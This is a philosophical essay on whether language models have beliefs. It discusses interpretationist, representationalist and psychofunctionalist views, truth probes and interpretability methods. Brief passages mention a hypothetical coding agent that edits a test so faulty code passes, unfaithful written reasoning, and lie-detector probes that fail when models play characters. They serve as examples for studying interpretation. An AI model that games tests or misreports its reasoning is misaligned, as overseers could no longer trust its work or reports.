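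If the first observation is right, the rest follows fairly easily. But anyone who calls the reply an apparent assertion has deliberately not accepted that observation, and Bender and Inie explicitly deny that chatbots answer questions. Cappelen and Dever argue that such descriptions of ChatGPT are literal rather than loose talk or pretence. They may well be right, but a description can be meant literally and still be false, as some people's descriptions of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from 1966, were.

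### Leaner and graded beliefs

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a weaker position, which they call modest inflationism. They treat people's readiness to attribute mental states to chatbots as evidence that chatbots have those states, though other facts can defeat it. They give this evidence most weight for metaphysically undemanding states, such as belief and desire, and much less for consciousness.

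Grzankowski and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor to describe an undemanding kind of belief. An "F-belief" is a belief as a representationalist defines it, an internal state with the right content and causal role. Human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness or some emotional quality. A critic could complain that this definition makes "models have beliefs" trivially true, since "belief" now means whatever models have. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that F-belief is a real kind of mental state and not an arbitrary list of conditions, so finding one in a model would be a discovery. A sceptic will still ask why F-belief counts as mental. Because F-beliefs are internal representations, a model's behaviour can't settle whether it has them and at most gives us a reason to look for them.

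Henry Shevlin, one of that group, puts more weight on behaviour in his own paper. He distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system produces its behaviour, from "shallow" ones, which mostly don't. Mental imagery is fairly deep. Some people report having none, yet do well at tasks such as rotating objects in the mind, and we say they manage without imagery, not that they have another kind of it. Nausea is deep too, because the concept is tied to a particular physiology. Belief looks shallow. If a friend never eats meat and campaigns against farming animals, we say she believes eating meat is wrong without checking how her brain produces that behaviour. Shevlin therefore thinks language models might be "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else.

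The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum disagree that belief is shallow. They think it is essential to beliefs that people acquire them automatically and feel bad when they meet contrary evidence. Shevlin accepts that language models would probably fail such tests. He compares the disagreement to the study of vision. The light receptors of vertebrates and insects respond to light in electrically opposite ways, so a theory of vertebrate vision would leave out insects, while a general theory of vision would include both. Likewise, people and models might share a broader kind of belief. Shevlin admits that a search for it might find nothing, or nothing more than interpretationism already offers.

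Shevlin also suggests giving up the idea that a state either is a belief or isn't. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't work out who did it or why. The philosopher Andy Egan thinks such delusions lie halfway between belief and imagination. Shevlin proposes scoring a state on several dimensions, such as how well it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other beliefs in reasoning, and how much emotion comes with it. A model's state might score high on combining with other beliefs and zero on emotion. These scores are more informative than a yes or no, but some of the disagreement would then be about which dimensions matter most.

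One objection is that the model is only playing the role of a believer. Shevlin replies that a role needs someone to play it. An actor's real intentions explain why his character sounds angry, and if nothing in a chatbot has intentions, it is unclear why treating it as a character predicts its behaviour so well. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who approach chatbots as interpretationists, raise the same difficulty in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* Training on human text may be enough to explain why this works for a base model that drifts from voice to voice, but Shevlin finds that explanation less convincing for assistants that keep a consistent character while searching the web and taking in new information.

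### The perfect lookup table

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that could carry on any conversation sensibly for an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins with the words exchanged so far and types out the next line. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster. Yet we could use the intentional stance to predict its replies as well as we predict a person's, so an interpretationist seems forced to say that it has beliefs.

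Lederman and Mahowald consider a similar case, in which ELIZA fools someone for an hour. They say that person would still be wrong to credit ELIZA with beliefs, because treating it as a lookup table would better predict its behaviour, including its mistakes. This reply doesn't work for Block's machine, which makes no telltale mistakes. An interpretationist must either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a condition about how a believer produces its behaviour.

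Functionalists already have such a condition. A single belief about Burundi helps produce Bob's answer to Alice, the map he draws and the road he takes. Block's machine talks like Bob, but every reply has its own entry, and somebody could delete one without affecting the others, so nothing in it plays the role of that belief. Block's example seems to show that behaviour alone isn't enough for belief, even in principle.

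The possibility of a machine that looks up its replies in a store of every sensible conversation counts much less against treating behaviour as evidence of belief than against the view that behaviour is enough for belief, because nobody could build such a machine. Even if only ten words could sensibly follow each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters can't be storing all its conversations. It may have memorised many individual answers, but it has to compute most of what it writes, so good performance across many topics is some evidence of how it does so.

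### Chess computers and thermostats

Another worry is that interpretationism attributes beliefs to too many things. We could explain why a thermostat switches on the heating by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. But an explanation based on the thermostat's design is just as easy to use for predictions and also covers cases such as a broken sensor, so talk of belief adds nothing.

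The chess computer is harder to exclude, because its opponents really do predict it best by asking what it wants and what it has noticed. Dennett accepted that it has beliefs, and described his view as "the broadest liberalism". Shevlin thinks that whatever human beliefs share with the states of a chess computer is too general to be of much use. The computer's states concern one game and can't combine with anything else, whereas a language model's belief-like states cover almost everything that people write about, and the model can combine them to reach new conclusions. On a graded view, then, the chess computer can have very thin beliefs about the board without being on a level with a language model, let alone with Bob. Lederman and Mahowald also point out that spiders and fish have beliefs according to many theories of belief, and nobody takes that to mean that these animals are highly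 intelligent.

### Whether models act

On Stalnaker's definition, a belief is partly a disposition to act, and a chatbot that only writes text doesn't seem to do much. In 2024 this was one of the main reasons to doubt that language models had beliefs. The first version of Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) found strong evidence that models represent the world, but left open whether they have robust dispositions to act. Its best evidence of action came from games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. An earlier ChatGPT model offered more as the proposer if it had previously played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein thought such adjustments suggested strategic thinking, but the earlier text about receiving offers might simply have made larger numbers more likely in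 the model's output.

They are more worried about instability. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any single goal. One reply they suggest is that each conversation may involve a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. The other is that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing them. This second reply needs care, because if we can explain every contradiction as a lie, we can attribute any belief to the model.

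By 2026 there was much better evidence that language models can act. The published version of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper adds a passage on coding agents, which divide a task into parts, write code across many files, run tests and change the plan when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is natural to describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to follow its current plan.

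METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long such tasks can be. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR originally found that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since added tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than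 10% in every variation of the analysis.

Suppose a long task contains 500 decisions, any of which could ruin it. An agent that completes the task half the time makes an uncorrected fatal mistake in only about one decision in 700. It could hardly do this without keeping track of what it has done and noticing its mistakes. The old objection that models don't act therefore no longer applies to agents like these, though it still applies to the bare-bones model.

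The results are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole rather than scored by an algorithm. These limits on what agents can do aren't much evidence against their having beliefs. Cappelen and Dever point out that children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody concludes that they have no minds. At the same time, a time horizon measures an agent's success, not whether its behaviour can be predicted from beliefs. Researchers can test that more directly by checking whether what a model says matches what it chooses.

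Goldstein and Levinstein have three reservations about agents. The first is that an agent starts each session with no memory of the last, so it never builds up a lasting set of beliefs. But some systems now keep memories for each user, and a belief that lasts for one long task can still guide that task. The second is that users set the agent's goals. I think this helps the interpreter, because it is easier to work out what an agent believes when we already know what it is trying to do. If somebody asks an agent to fix a program that gets dates wrong, and the agent rewrites the code that handles leap years, we can tell where it thought the fault was.

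The third and more serious reservation is that an agent's behaviour comes from pre-training, post-training, hidden instructions and the user's request together, and its apparent goals may be a mixture of these. If the agent edits the test so that the faulty program passes, it may have had the same belief about leap years but a different goal. An interpreter who sees only the edited test can't tell whether the agent misunderstood the fault or wasn't trying to fix it. To find out, the interpreter would have to watch what the agent does when it has no test to pass.

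## The view that belief is an internal representation of truth

Another way to find out what the agent believed about leap years is to look inside it. Representationalists think the answer lies there, because they take a belief to be a state inside the believer. They treat behaviour as evidence of belief, much as a fever is evidence of infection. That evidence is often good, but Block's machine shows that a system could in principle behave in all the right ways without having any of the right internal states.

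### Fodor's belief box

Jerry Fodor developed the best-known version of the theory. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) explain in *Against dispositionalism* that, on this theory, to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation, which is built from parts rather like a sentence. If Bob believes that it will rain and Alice hopes that it will, they have representations with the same content, but their minds use them differently. Philosophers sometimes picture this as a "belief box" and a "desire box" that can hold copies of the same sentence. Representations built from parts would also easily explain why anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can usually think that the mouse sees the tiger, because both thoughts would contain the same parts in a different order.

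Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support the theory with an old experiment on sorting playing cards. People told to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both groups end up with the same pile, so the difference presumably comes from the form in which they represent the task.

Applied to a language model, the theory raises two questions: whether the network has states with contents such as "Burundi is south of Rwanda", and whether it treats any of those contents as true. On the first, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. Herrmann and Levinstein concentrate on the second. (F-belief, which Grzankowski and colleagues consider undemanding, also depends on both.)

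### Why look inside a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth mostly for practical reasons, and don't claim that every belief requires one. The usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on models. One is to tie money to the accuracy of people's forecasts. Suppose Bob's credence in rain is 0.8, and he has to pay a fine equal to the square of the gap between the number he announces and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If he announces 0.8, his expected fine is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16. If he exaggerates and announces 1, it is 0.20. So Bob has a financial reason to announce his real credence. A model can't receive money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

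Asking the model what it believes isn't much better. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that a model can answer such a question in a way that suits its training without drawing on any record of its own beliefs. However, researchers can read every activation in a network, change any of them, and restart the model from exactly the same state, which they can't do with a human brain.

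Herrmann and Levinstein also wrote in 2024 that models do no long-term planning, which is no longer true of coding agents. Behaviour is therefore better evidence of belief than it was. But it still reflects beliefs and goals together, as the case of the edited test shows, and that is now probably the best reason to examine a model's internal representations.

Some researchers hope to find an internal representation of truth, which they define as a mechanism by which a model tags sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag along with other information to determine what it writes.

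### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a candidate representation is belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. A hypothetical network can illustrate them. It has only two activations, *x* and *y*, for each sentence it reads, whereas a real network has thousands. A probe ignores *y* and converts *x* into a number between 0 and 1 using the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

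| Sentence | Activations (*x*, *y*) | Probe's output *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Burundi is south of Rwanda. | (3, 1) | 0.95 |
| Uganda is south of Rwanda. | (−3, 1) | 0.05 |
| Rwanda is north of Burundi. | (2.8, 1) | 0.94 |
| Burundi is not south of Rwanda. | (−3, 1) | 0.05 |
| Seven is greater than two. | (3, −2) | 0.95 |
| Two is greater than seven. | (−3, −2) | 0.05 |

The probe is right about every sentence, so *x* meets the standard of accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on questions that the model should be able to answer, just as someone interpreting a foreign language would start with talk about the chairs in the room, not monetary policy. They require it because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. If a state were usually wrong about the facts without harming the model's performance, calling it a belief would not help explain that performance.

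However, a probe can easily be accurate without measuring truth. Researchers have to label the test sentences as true or false, so they can use only settled, uncontroversial facts, and on those facts truth coincides with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including being commonly believed, being accepted by scientists, and being true while containing no negation. Suppose *x* actually measures how often people write about the things in a sentence as standing in that relation, and the word "not" has no effect on the network. The probe would still do well on the other five sentences, but "Burundi is not south of Rwanda" would score about 2 instead of −3. Some real probes have failed on negated sentences in much the same way.

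A test of coherence would reveal the mistake. At *x* = 2 the probe outputs 0.88, so it would give 0.95 to a sentence and 0.88 to its negation, but credences in the two should add up to 1. Coherence also requires that a sentence and its paraphrase get nearly the same number, as the first and third sentences in the table do, and that the representation cover combinations such as "Burundi is south of Rwanda and seven is greater than two". Without coherence, we wouldn't know which of several conflicting numbers to treat as the model's opinion.

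Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Because these tests don't depend on the answers, they can't distinguish the truth from a consistent falsehood. A conspiracy theorist's view of the world may be perfectly coherent, and a network that can write in his voice may well keep track of that view. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many existing probes fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs.

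Uniformity requires the same method of decoding to work for every subject. In the table, *x* encodes whether a sentence is true, for both places and numbers, while *y* only encodes which of the two the sentence is about. If true sentences about numbers were instead at (0, 3) and false ones at (0, −3), the network would still distinguish them, but the probe would give 0.5 to each, and the model would seem to have no view on whether seven is greater than two. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity so that researchers can read a model's beliefs about things nobody knows, which means trusting a probe on subjects where they can't check it. On their account, a representation could still be highly uniform without using one direction in one layer, for example if the truth of more complicated sentences appeared in later layers and researchers had a theory that predicted where to look.

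Still, a tag meaning "textbooks assert this" might also be uniform, accurate and fairly coherent. That leaves the standard of use, which requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose someone asks for directions from Rwanda to Burundi, and the model, with *x* at 3 for "Burundi is south of Rwanda", sends the driver south. A researcher then changes *x* to −3 and leaves *y* alone. If the model now sends the driver north, it was using *x*. If the directions stay the same, *x* could be read by the researcher but the model wasn't using it, at least for this task. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about brains, arguing that putting information into an easily decoded form may not make it a representation if no other part of the system receives it.

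An edit can also change the output without altering any belief, for example if *x* just made the model more likely to write the word "south". To rule this out, a researcher could ask which of the two countries is further from the equator. Both lie south of it, so a model that has come to believe that Burundi is north of Rwanda should now answer "Rwanda", which contains no compass direction.

Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should write "is" after it instead of "are". The expected effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goals, because a model with the goal of misleading the driver needs to know where Burundi is as much as a helpful one does. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody yet understands the overall algorithm well enough to test use across many tasks.

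A tag that marks what textbooks say remains a hard case, since a model might use that too. If the model used the tag only when writing textbooks, the tag would be information about textbooks. But if the model also relied on it to plan routes and answer questions about the equator, it would be treating what textbooks say as true, as many people do, and it is hard to see why the tag would not be a belief.

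### The uncle with the wrong stock tips

Levinstein and Herrmann use a story about an uncle to show why information that we can read isn't necessarily a belief. A man forecasts share prices for a living, relying entirely on tips from his uncle, who is always wrong. The nephew reverses every tip, so his forecasts are excellent, but the uncle believes the opposite of each forecast and buys shares accordingly. A probe is like the nephew because it is trained to be right, whatever the network does with the same information.

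To diagnose the problem, they turn to the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input:

1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

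Harding measures information in bits. If half of a set of sentences are true, our uncertainty about whether a given sentence is true is 1 bit before we look at the activations. The information in the activations is 1 bit minus the uncertainty that remains once we know them. A probe's average loss can't be lower than that remaining uncertainty, so if the loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information. By this measure, an uncle whose tips are always wrong is as informative as one whose tips are always right. But he fails the condition of use, because he never acts on the reverse of his tips.

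Harding proposes testing whether a system uses information by removing it and seeing whether the system does its task less well. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations, so the edit should hide the property from every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, while leaving everything else intact. For example, when researchers erased the distinction between singular and plural from a model's activations, the model chose verbs less well. That would have been weak evidence that the model used the distinction if the edit had also corrupted other information about the nouns.

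Harding includes misrepresentation to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. A model might reject the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. Herrmann and Levinstein think the condition is redundant for belief, because anything that can tag sentences as true can also mistakenly tag false ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out too, and objects to defining representation relative to a task. That objection matters more for belief than for grammar, because Bob can use his belief about Burundi for different tasks, such as answering a quiz question today and planning a journey next year.

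### Logging what a model thinks

An interpreter needs to know more than an agent's beliefs, since the agent that edited the test may have understood the fault but had a bad goal. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. They need to know more than which concepts are active, because when a network represents killing and humans, the content might be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may be trying to cause one.

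Chalmers challenges researchers to develop "thought logging", in which one system records another's attitudes, such as goals and judgements, as they occur. The log of a chess program might list the goal of winning, then a judgement, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes *p* is arguably also disposed to believe "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. The log might therefore include only active attitudes, which a network encodes in its activations, and omit the dormant ones in its weights. Ideally it would also record the reasons for each attitude.

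When Chalmers reviewed the main methods in January 2025, none came close. One method, causal tracing, locates single facts. Researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scramble the activations for the tower so that the model no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. By editing the layer that matters most, they can make the model say "Rome", and it will even advise people who want to see the tower to fly there. But the new "belief" is fragile. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". The method also works on only one fact at a time, and researchers have to choose that fact in advance.

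Probes usually have that limitation too. Researchers also need to know which propositions are true to train them. Some newer probes detect names and countries separately and then match them, so they can detect that a model represents Greg as living in Italy without a special probe for that proposition. So far these newer probes work only in small, artificial settings, and it isn't obvious how to extend any of these probes from beliefs to goals.

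Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. They are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The largest one Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with about 100 active at a time. One feature seemed to stand for Rwanda. But a log of active features might contain only "Rwanda, Burundi, south", which wouldn't show which country is south of the other, or whether the model believes the claim or is just supposing it.

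The reasoning that many models now write out before answering avoids this problem because it is already in sentences and may mention goals and probabilities. But it is often unfaithful, meaning it gives a false account of how the model reached its answer, and it probably leaves out a great deal. More recent work hasn't removed the difficulty, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

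Even a perfect record of a network's computations might not determine what its states are about. On many theories, a thought is about water only if the thinker has the right causal connection to water, so identifying the thought would require information about the world outside the network. Chalmers suggests that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" would often be enough without that information.

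### Believers who are mistaken

The standard of accuracy seems to imply that anyone who is systematically wrong has no beliefs. Suppose developers train a network only on invented geography, in which Burundi lies north of Rwanda and Kenya is on the Atlantic. The network uses a single coherent representation of this geography to answer questions, draw maps and plan journeys. It is natural to say that the network has false beliefs and that its developers are to blame for them.

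Herrmann and Levinstein accept that asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence would be more philosophically appealing, since its developers control the evidence and could deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes's demon. They prefer accuracy because it is easier to test, and because explaining success requires true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones. They also see accuracy as a starting point, because once researchers have found the representation using questions the model gets right, they can use it to discover what the model gets wrong.

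That is a good defence of using accuracy to find beliefs, but it doesn't make accuracy part of what a belief is. Chalmers seems right to treat a stable wrong answer as a sign of a false belief, just as a stable right answer is a sign of a true one. When a model's answer depends on the wording of the question, he suggests that the model may be somewhere between believing and not believing.

### Beliefs with no single location

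Uniformity may also be too strict a requirement, since nobody has found a single place in the human brain where beliefs are stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that the belief box was never meant as a claim about storage. In their view, people store beliefs in separate fragments, which may contradict one another. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The contradiction could persist because he drew on different fragments at different times.

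Herrmann and Levinstein largely concede the point. They say that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation, and they describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. So a failure to find a single direction of truth may only mean that the model's beliefs are hard to read. But the pieces do need some connection. If every sentence had its own tag that could never combine with another, the network would be much like Block's machine, and it couldn't combine what it had learned about Burundi with what it had learned about the equator.

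In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel thinks we should stop looking for hidden facts of this kind. On his view, to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions to act, feel and think, and representationalists are "reifying a cartoon sketch of the mind". Elsewhere he asks whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that experiments can answer this, because people should generally be quicker to confirm what they have stored than what they have to infer. Such an experiment might well show what people have stored, but it would still be odd to say that an astronomer who took a moment longer to confirm that there are fewer than 127 planets hadn't believed it until then.

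### The strict psychological account

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum themselves require more than a representation for belief. As psychofunctionalists, they leave it to cognitive science to discover the causal role that defines belief. The laws they cite are about people, who acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad about contrary evidence, and relieve the discomfort in whatever way is easiest, which often isn't the most rational.

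In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs for a long time for no purpose, then asked them to tell the next participants that it had been fun. They paid some people $1 for this lie and others $20. Afterwards, those paid $1 said they had enjoyed the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, while people who had lied for $1 could keep thinking well of themselves only by deciding that the task hadn't been so boring.

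Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account would probably exclude language models, though they don't discuss them. A model can write that it hates to be contradicted, but there is no obvious reason to think that contrary evidence puts it into an unpleasant state that it is motivated to escape. Chalmers thinks a definition of belief based on human psychology would be chauvinistic, since it might also exclude Martians who gave every sign of having beliefs. If the ordinary word turned out to be that narrow, he would define a broader one to cover people, Martians and AI systems. A strict psychofunctionalist could reply that the broader word refers to something other than belief.

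The evidence for structured representations doesn't depend on the laws about discomfort. After people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", a "3" flashed too briefly for them to notice makes them respond faster to "8", but a flashed "8" doesn't make them respond faster to "3". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this to show that people draw inferences automatically from the form of what they represent. A network could do that without feeling anything.

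Discomfort is also probably not essential to belief, even in people. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's own reading of the research, it generally comes from a conflict with someone's belief that he is good, clever or consistent, so a correction about the geography of central Africa should cause little discomfort. If Bob looked at an atlas and changed his mind about Burundi without discomfort, we would not conclude that he had never held the earlier belief.

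## Whether an explanation by prediction excludes an explanation by belief

All three theories of belief leave open whether a language model could believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda. According to the superfluity argument, we have no reason to suppose so, but that follows only if the explanation by prediction competes with the explanation by belief (the third premise) and is the better of the two (the fourth). Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both premises.

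They describe a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor may conclude that she memorised the answers to his questions, which competes with the explanation that she can do arithmetic. She was also writing whatever would earn her marks, but this explanation competes with neither of the others, since memorising the answers and doing the arithmetic are both ways of earning marks.

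### Levels of explanation

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin discusses the argument that talk of a system's mental states is redundant once we have a complete account of how it computes its output. He calls this the architectural redundancy argument. He replies with a distinction from the cognitive scientist David Marr, who thought we could analyse almost any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system does and why, the algorithmic level the steps by which it does it, and the implementational level the physical parts that carry out those steps.

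Shevlin's example is how people sense temperature, which can be explained in three compatible ways. The first describes the task, which is to detect when the surroundings are too hot or too cold. The second describes how the nervous system does this, by comparing the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells. The third describes the physical parts, which are nerve cells in the skin that send signals up the spinal cord to the brain.

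Shevlin places next-token prediction at Marr's computational level and matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's arithmetic, at the algorithmic level. Marr had no separate level for beliefs, so his scheme doesn't show that a model has any. But a representationalist could easily place them at the algorithmic level. If a network tags some sentences as true and uses the tags to compute its output, the tagging is part of its algorithm. In that case "it predicts the next token" describes the network's task, and "it believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda" describes part of how it performs the task.

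Most people accept that neurons and thoughts can both explain what a person does. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore argue that the debunker must either accept that the same reasoning rules out human beliefs or explain why the two kinds of explanation compete in a model but not in a person. Some philosophers, such as Paul Churchland, have argued that neuroscience will replace talk of beliefs altogether, but on their view language models are no different from people in this respect.

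### Kim's exclusion problem

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best argument for insisting that the explanations compete. Applied to Bob, it goes like this:

1. Bob's belief depends on the state of his brain but isn't the same thing as that state.
2. The state of his brain is enough to make his lips form the word "Burundi".
3. An event doesn't normally have two separate causes that are each enough to produce it.
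4. So Bob's belief does nothing to cause his answer.

A debunker can apply Kim's argument to a model, with the network's arithmetic in place of the brain. Philosophers still disagree about which step to reject. Grzankowski and colleagues note that many would rather accept that behavior has two sufficient causes than deny that beliefs cause anything. They quote Jerry Fodor, who wrote that "it's the end of the world" if his wanting something isn't literally responsible for his reaching for it.

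Kim's argument is a poor reason to doubt only the beliefs of machines, because it applies equally to human beliefs. It also applies to prediction. "Predicting the next token" is itself a higher-level description of the arithmetic, so if the arithmetic leaves no causal role for belief, it leaves none for prediction either. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber make a related point. Someone determined to reduce models to their lowest level should call them "just number crunchers" and deny that they do anything with words at all, but nobody is tempted to say that.

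Kim himself thought that the problem need not apply to beliefs. If believing something means being in whatever state plays a certain causal role, then Bob's belief is the brain state that plays that role. Step 1 is then false, and there is only one cause. (Kim didn't think this would work for the felt quality of pain, because he doubted that a causal role could define it.) A functionalist can treat a network the same way. If some pattern of activations plays the role of a belief about Burundi, then the belief is that pattern, which is part of the arithmetic that produces the answer.

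### What to expect from each explanation

Even if the two explanations competed, the one by prediction would exclude the one by belief only if it were better. Its main advantage is parsimony, since it doesn't assume any beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that parsimony is a reason to prefer one explanation only when both are otherwise equally good. They object that prediction can explain any output after the fact, much as "matter in motion" can explain anything a person does.

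We can check this complaint by asking BOT four more questions:

- **Paraphrase:** Which country would a traveller enter by crossing Rwanda's southern border?
- **Translation:** Which country is south of Rwanda? (asked in French)
- **Negation:** Which of Burundi and Uganda is not south of Rwanda?
- **Route:** A driver leaves Kigali, Rwanda's capital, for Burundi late in the afternoon. On which side of the car is the sun? (It is on the right, because she is heading south and the sun is in the west.)

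The table shows what to expect if BOT predicts tokens, if it has the belief, and if it has only a shallow association. In the last case, BOT has learned that "Burundi" often appears near "south" and "Rwanda" in English text.

| Question | BOT predicts the next token | BOT believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda | BOT has only a shallow association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A likely continuation | "Burundi" | Probably "Burundi", since the key words are similar |
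| Translation | A likely continuation | "Le Burundi" | No reason to expect the right answer |
| Negation | A likely continuation | "Uganda" | "Burundi", because the same words are present |
| Route | A likely continuation | "On the right" | A guess |

The belief column assumes that BOT is trying to answer correctly, understands French and knows where the sun sets. We would have to work out the geography ourselves to make the prediction column more informative, and we still wouldn't know how BOT does it.

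The explanation that competes with belief is shallow association, because the two lead us to expect different answers from BOT. BOT could predict tokens in either way, so knowing that it predicts tokens doesn't help us choose between them.

Suppose a sceptic is certain that BOT predicts tokens. She thinks the probability that it does so using the belief is 0.2, and the probability that it does so by shallow association is 0.8 (assume, for simplicity, that these are the only possibilities). She also thinks that BOT would get all four questions right with probability 0.9 if it has the belief and 0.1 if it doesn't. If BOT gets them all right, her probability that it has the belief should rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. She can make this change while remaining certain that BOT predicts tokens.

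Grzankowski and colleagues make the same point about the Sally-Anne test, in which a child or a model must say where Sally will look for something that Anne moved while Sally was away. Some critics expect a model that passes to fail when the details of the story change. That expectation follows from the hypothesis that the model is matching superficial patterns, not from the fact that it predicts tokens.

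A wrong answer to the negated question would support the association hypothesis, but not conclusively, because people make similar slips. Many people who are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues report that early or small language models often did the same. A network could also fall between the last two columns. If it had many associations in several languages, it might get the first three questions right without anything like a map. A functionalist would say that the more kinds of question a single piece of stored information helps to answer, the closer it comes to being a belief.

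Still, Grzankowski and colleagues go too far in saying that explanations from training predict nothing. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is a common sort of text, even on tasks where how common it is shouldn't matter. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was probable, but only 13% of the time when it was improbable. On reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. Nobody would have expected these gaps if they assumed that GPT-4 had simply learned the rule for each task and was applying it. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

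McCoy and colleagues compare the effects of a model's origins on its performance to back pain. People's backs hurt partly because the human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, but people do walk on two. Similarly, a model's origins can affect how well it does something without showing that it doesn't really do it. Their approach suggests that a model will be more reliable about Rwanda's neighbours than about places that are seldom mentioned, but the same is probably true of people.

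Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone doesn't explain why the first can answer questions about the pitchers of the 1970s but can't tell you how to whisk an egg. Someone who thinks prediction rules out belief could reply that the first model was trained on a lot of text about baseball. But then the explanation depends on what the model learned from that text, which might include beliefs about baseball.

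### Inferring how a system works from what it was trained for

Levinstein and Herrmann think the argument from prediction confuses means and ends. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make a profit. Similarly, keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein later describe the mistake as inferring how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is, and add in a note that "goal" here strictly means the training objective. This clarification matters because a network, unlike an investor, need not want to achieve its objective, or want anything.

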